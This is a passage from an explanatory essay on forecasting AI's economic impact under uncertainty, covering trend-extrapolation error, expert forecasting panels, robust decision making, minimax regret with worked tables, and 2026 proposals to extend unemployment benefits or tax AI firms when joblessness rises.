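error variance = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The table gives the part in parentheses:

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 32 |

The typical error grows with the square root of these numbers. With five yearly changes, an error twenty years ahead is about nine times as large as one a year ahead. When the forecast reaches as many years ahead as the data go back, new surprises and the uncertain trend contribute equally to the error. Farmer and Lafond also multiply the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate *K* as well. This doubles the variance when *m* is 5 but adds only about 7% when *m* is 33.

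Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013, and the yearly changes in the natural log of cost varied around that trend with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the trend continues, the median forecast for ten years ahead is about 37% of the starting cost. The standard deviation of that forecast, also in log cost, is 0.15 × √13 = 0.54, so the cost should have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 21% and 63% of its starting level.

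To test the method, Farmer and Lafond picked many past dates, estimated a trend from the five yearly changes before each one, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead for 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

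Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to surprises that tend to come in runs, so one unusually good year often follows another. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. For solar modules, doubling the variance widens the ten-year range to between about 17% and 79% of the starting cost. The adjustment matters even more for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance, approximately, that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, while the simple formula would have put it at about 1%.

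The test has some weaknesses. They chose the size of the correction to fit the same forecasts they were testing, and a separate estimate from the data was lower. They also dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they had not clearly become cheaper. A forecaster doesn't know which group a new technology will belong to. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the method predicted, whereas Meng and colleagues found that model-based forecasts had underestimated progress in recent energy technologies.

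No one has shown that the formula works for AI, but it illustrates how uncertain a long forecast from little data can be. For someone who projects four yearly changes in AI use ten years ahead, the formula gives 10 + 100/4 = 35, and 25 of the 35 comes from not knowing the trend. A realistic range would therefore be very wide even if nothing about how AI spreads changed. The formula also doesn't account for limits, such as the 100% ceiling on the share of companies that can adopt a tool.

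### Asking the same people again

A new survey may give an earlier date for advanced AI than an old one because people changed their minds or because the researchers asked different people. Surveying the same panel repeatedly can help distinguish between these explanations. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and other groups every month. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey and found that panelists' ratings of AI's impact had risen. Even in a panel, though, the average may shift partly because some people drop out.

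A panel can also forecast the steps that would lead to a distant event. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions on the idea that AI will rapidly improve AI. The questions covered nearer developments, such as technology companies' hiring and infrastructure spending. If these forecasts prove wrong, the panelists have a reason to reconsider the larger prediction long before its due date.

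Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If they measured variation as variance, an official who consults one typical expert should widen that expert's range by about 40% (√2 ≈ 1.41) to reflect the whole group. The experts have also written 1.7 million words so far explaining their forecasts, which can show whether two people disagree about the technology or about how employers will use it.

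Identifying the best forecasters takes longer than people might expect. Suppose 70% of the events on a list will happen. A panelist who says "70%" every time expects a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says "50%" expects 0.25. Because luck affects both scores, it would take about 80 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Questions about AI often depend on the same few advances, so 80 of them may contain much less information than 80 independent questions.

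Panel results also depend on careful wording. LEAP's organizers asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which early summaries presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person could give that answer because they were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", or because they thought there was a 23% chance that all of them would. The organizers changed their report after critics pointed this out.

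### Choosing without reliable odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can know or estimate the odds, such as roulette and car insurance, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't.

Forecasters should still give numbers for AI because, as many statisticians point out, people can always state the odds at which they would bet, even on a unique event. But odds based on little evidence can change a great deal after one conversation, so a government shouldn't commit for twenty years to a plan that works only if those odds are right.

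In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out an alternative to the usual approach of agreeing on the probabilities and then finding the best plan. In their method, robust decision making, analysts start with a plan, use a computer to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again.

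A retraining agency, for example, might test its plan against different rates of AI adoption by employers, numbers of layoffs in the same towns, and declines in tax revenue. Suppose the plan fails almost only when layoffs are concentrated and revenue falls sharply. The agency then has to decide whether that combination is likely enough to justify a reserve fund for the worst-hit towns, but it doesn't have to agree on the probability of every future.

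Organizations without such a model can use scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of a few different futures. Sarma and colleagues, who drafted most of their text with language models and then checked it, compare this to defense planning, where officers prepare for a plausible and very damaging attack without first agreeing on its probability. Scenarios help planners find gaps in a plan, but a vivid one can easily start to feel like a prediction.

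Some actions are useful in nearly every scenario. Sarma and colleagues include building government expertise in AI, developing the capacity to test AI systems, and tracking their abilities better. The value of other policies depends on timing. Strict safety rules that take effect soon make most sense if powerful AI is near, and waiting to see what happens to workers makes sense only if change is slow.

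An adaptive plan starts with modest steps and specifies what would lead to larger ones. Under the British Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from floods until 2100, the agency monitors sea level and other conditions, and can bring forward major decisions, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, if the water rises faster than expected. A good warning sign has a measure, a threshold and an agreed response, and appears early enough for people to carry it out.

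### Comparing plans by regret

Planners can compare plans without probabilities by calculating each plan's *regret*, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best available plan would. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows invented costs in billions of dollars, with regret in parentheses.

| Plan | Small change | Medium change | Large change | Largest regret |
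|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Adapt in steps | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 40 (0) | 10 |
| Prepare fully | 40 (40) | 40 (25) | 40 (0) | 40 |

If the change is large, for instance, doing nothing costs 100 and the best plan costs 40, so the regret from doing nothing is 60. Adapting in steps is the preferred plan because its maximum regret, 10, is the smallest.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, compares this rule with one that considers only the worst outcome, which it describes as often too conservative. In the table, the worst cost is 40 both for adapting in steps and for preparing fully, so the worst-outcome rule ranks them equally, even though adapting in steps is much cheaper if the change is small or medium. The review also cites a 2012 paper in which Iverson applied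 minimax regret to climate policy, where people disagree about how much the planet will warm and how much damage this will do.

The result depends on the costs. Suppose large change comes so abruptly that adapting in steps costs 90 instead of 40. The largest regret from adapting is then 90 − 40 = 50, so preparing fully has the lowest maximum regret, at 40. This is true whenever adapting to large change costs more than 80. Doing nothing can also have the lowest maximum regret. If adapting in steps costs 20, 25 and 40 in the three futures, and doing nothing costs 0, 30 and 50, the largest regret is 20 for adapting and 10 for doing nothing.

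The original table also makes the strong and easily missed assumption that preparing fully is never cheaper than adapting in steps, even when the change is large. Anyone who accepts those costs has already accepted that a government can catch up in time, which is often what people disagree about.

The choice of futures matters as much as the costs. If we add a future of extreme change in which doing nothing costs 300, adapting in steps costs 200 and preparing fully costs 80, the largest regret for adapting in steps rises to 120, and preparing fully becomes the best option under the rule. The rule gives this future the same weight as the others, whether its probability is one in three or one in a million. A pessimist can therefore get the preferred result by adding a catastrophe, as can a skeptic by leaving one out.

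Rough probabilities help to prevent this. In the original table, if small change has a 90% chance, medium change 8% and large change 2%, the expected cost is 4.4 for doing nothing and 11 for adapting in steps. Minimax regret still favors adapting because it ignores these probabilities. If medium and large change are equally likely, doing nothing has the lower expected cost only when the chance of small change is above about 79%. Officials who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 79%.

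### When the warning comes too late

Suppose unemployment is 4.5%, and a government plans to start building a retraining program if the rate reaches 6.5%. Building the program takes a year. If unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the program opens after 32 months, with unemployment at 7.7%. If it rises by 0.5 points a month, the program opens after 16 months, with unemployment at 12.5%. If the government had built the program in advance and needed only a month to open it, unemployment in the faster case would have been 7% when the program opened.

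Waiting for evidence before acting is safer when the preparation is already done. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing economic policies on observed effects, such as job losses, but warn that retraining capacity and better benefit systems can take years of legislation and administrative work to build. They want security measures to start earlier, when an AI system first demonstrates a dangerous ability.

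They also doubt that setting a threshold will make people act when it is crossed. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, yet no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means once it arrives, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use most indicators as prompts for reassessment. In one of their examples, AI automates more than half of AI research, and planners must revise any assumption that powerful AI is far away.

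### A call to act and a rule for acting

Economists who disagree about what AI will do have still agreed that people should prepare. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They said AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called for work to understand the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward helping people.

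Acemoglu signed it, although he expects only a small rise in productivity over the next decade. His signature is consistent with that forecast, since a person can think large change unlikely and still want to be ready for it. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support, which soon approached 2,000 signatures, partly to vague wording. Nobody could score the statement as a forecast, because "may" and "could" are compatible with almost any probability. It also calls for two quite different things, studying AI's effects and steering the technology. Studying the effects is useful in nearly every future and does little harm if they turn out to be small. Steering could do a lot of good or a lot of harm,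 depending on who does it and how.

The economist John Cochrane objected mainly to steering AI. He argued that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing," and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Governments did eventually regulate steam boilers, but only after explosions showed what needed regulating. Anton Korinek, an organizer of the statement who is on leave at Anthropic, had already answered this kind of argument. He said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt while AI may allow only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." Who is right depends largely on how abruptly the change comes, and the statement gives no evidence on that.

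A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 is much more specific about the measure, the threshold and the response. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26. Officials would not have to prove that AI caused the layoffs, which would be very hard to do person by person. If a normal recession raises unemployment to 8.5%, people who have lost their jobs will still need the money.

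Some preparation would come before any crisis. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028. But longer benefits help only if states can pay them on time. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states' outdated systems struggled with the number of claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions. This problem is real, though Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI and jobs.

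A high threshold can also miss serious harm. The missing jobs for young workers in exposed occupations amount to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the payroll data. Even if each one meant another unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about a percentage point. A high threshold can also delay help when unemployment rises slowly. If the rate rose from 4.5% by 0.2 points a month, it would take 20 months to reach 8.5%, and people laid off at the start would have used up 26 weeks of benefits more than a year earlier. Smaller benefit extensions that begin at lower unemployment rates would help them.

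A House bill would tax AI companies at rates that rise gradually with unemployment, rather than relying on one high threshold. The tax would apply to either their revenue or the value of the tokens (small units of data) that their models process, whichever yields more. The rates would start at 3% of revenue and 2% of token value while unemployment is 5% or less, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. A gradual increase leaves less to argue about when unemployment is close to a threshold, but the tax would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

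Both bills rely on the unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 8 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 8%. If three of them give up looking, it falls to 5.2% (5 ÷ 97), though nobody has found a job. Anthropic also uses unemployment as its main trigger, and therefore recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force too.

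The rate also can't show whether the lost jobs will come back. A year of benefits suits someone whose employer will hire again after a recession, but it is less useful to someone whose occupation has disappeared and who may need a new career or another source of income. Congress could address this by requiring a review whenever unemployment stays above 8.5% for three months. By then, people who were about to use up their 26 weeks when the longer benefits began would still have about three months of payments left.
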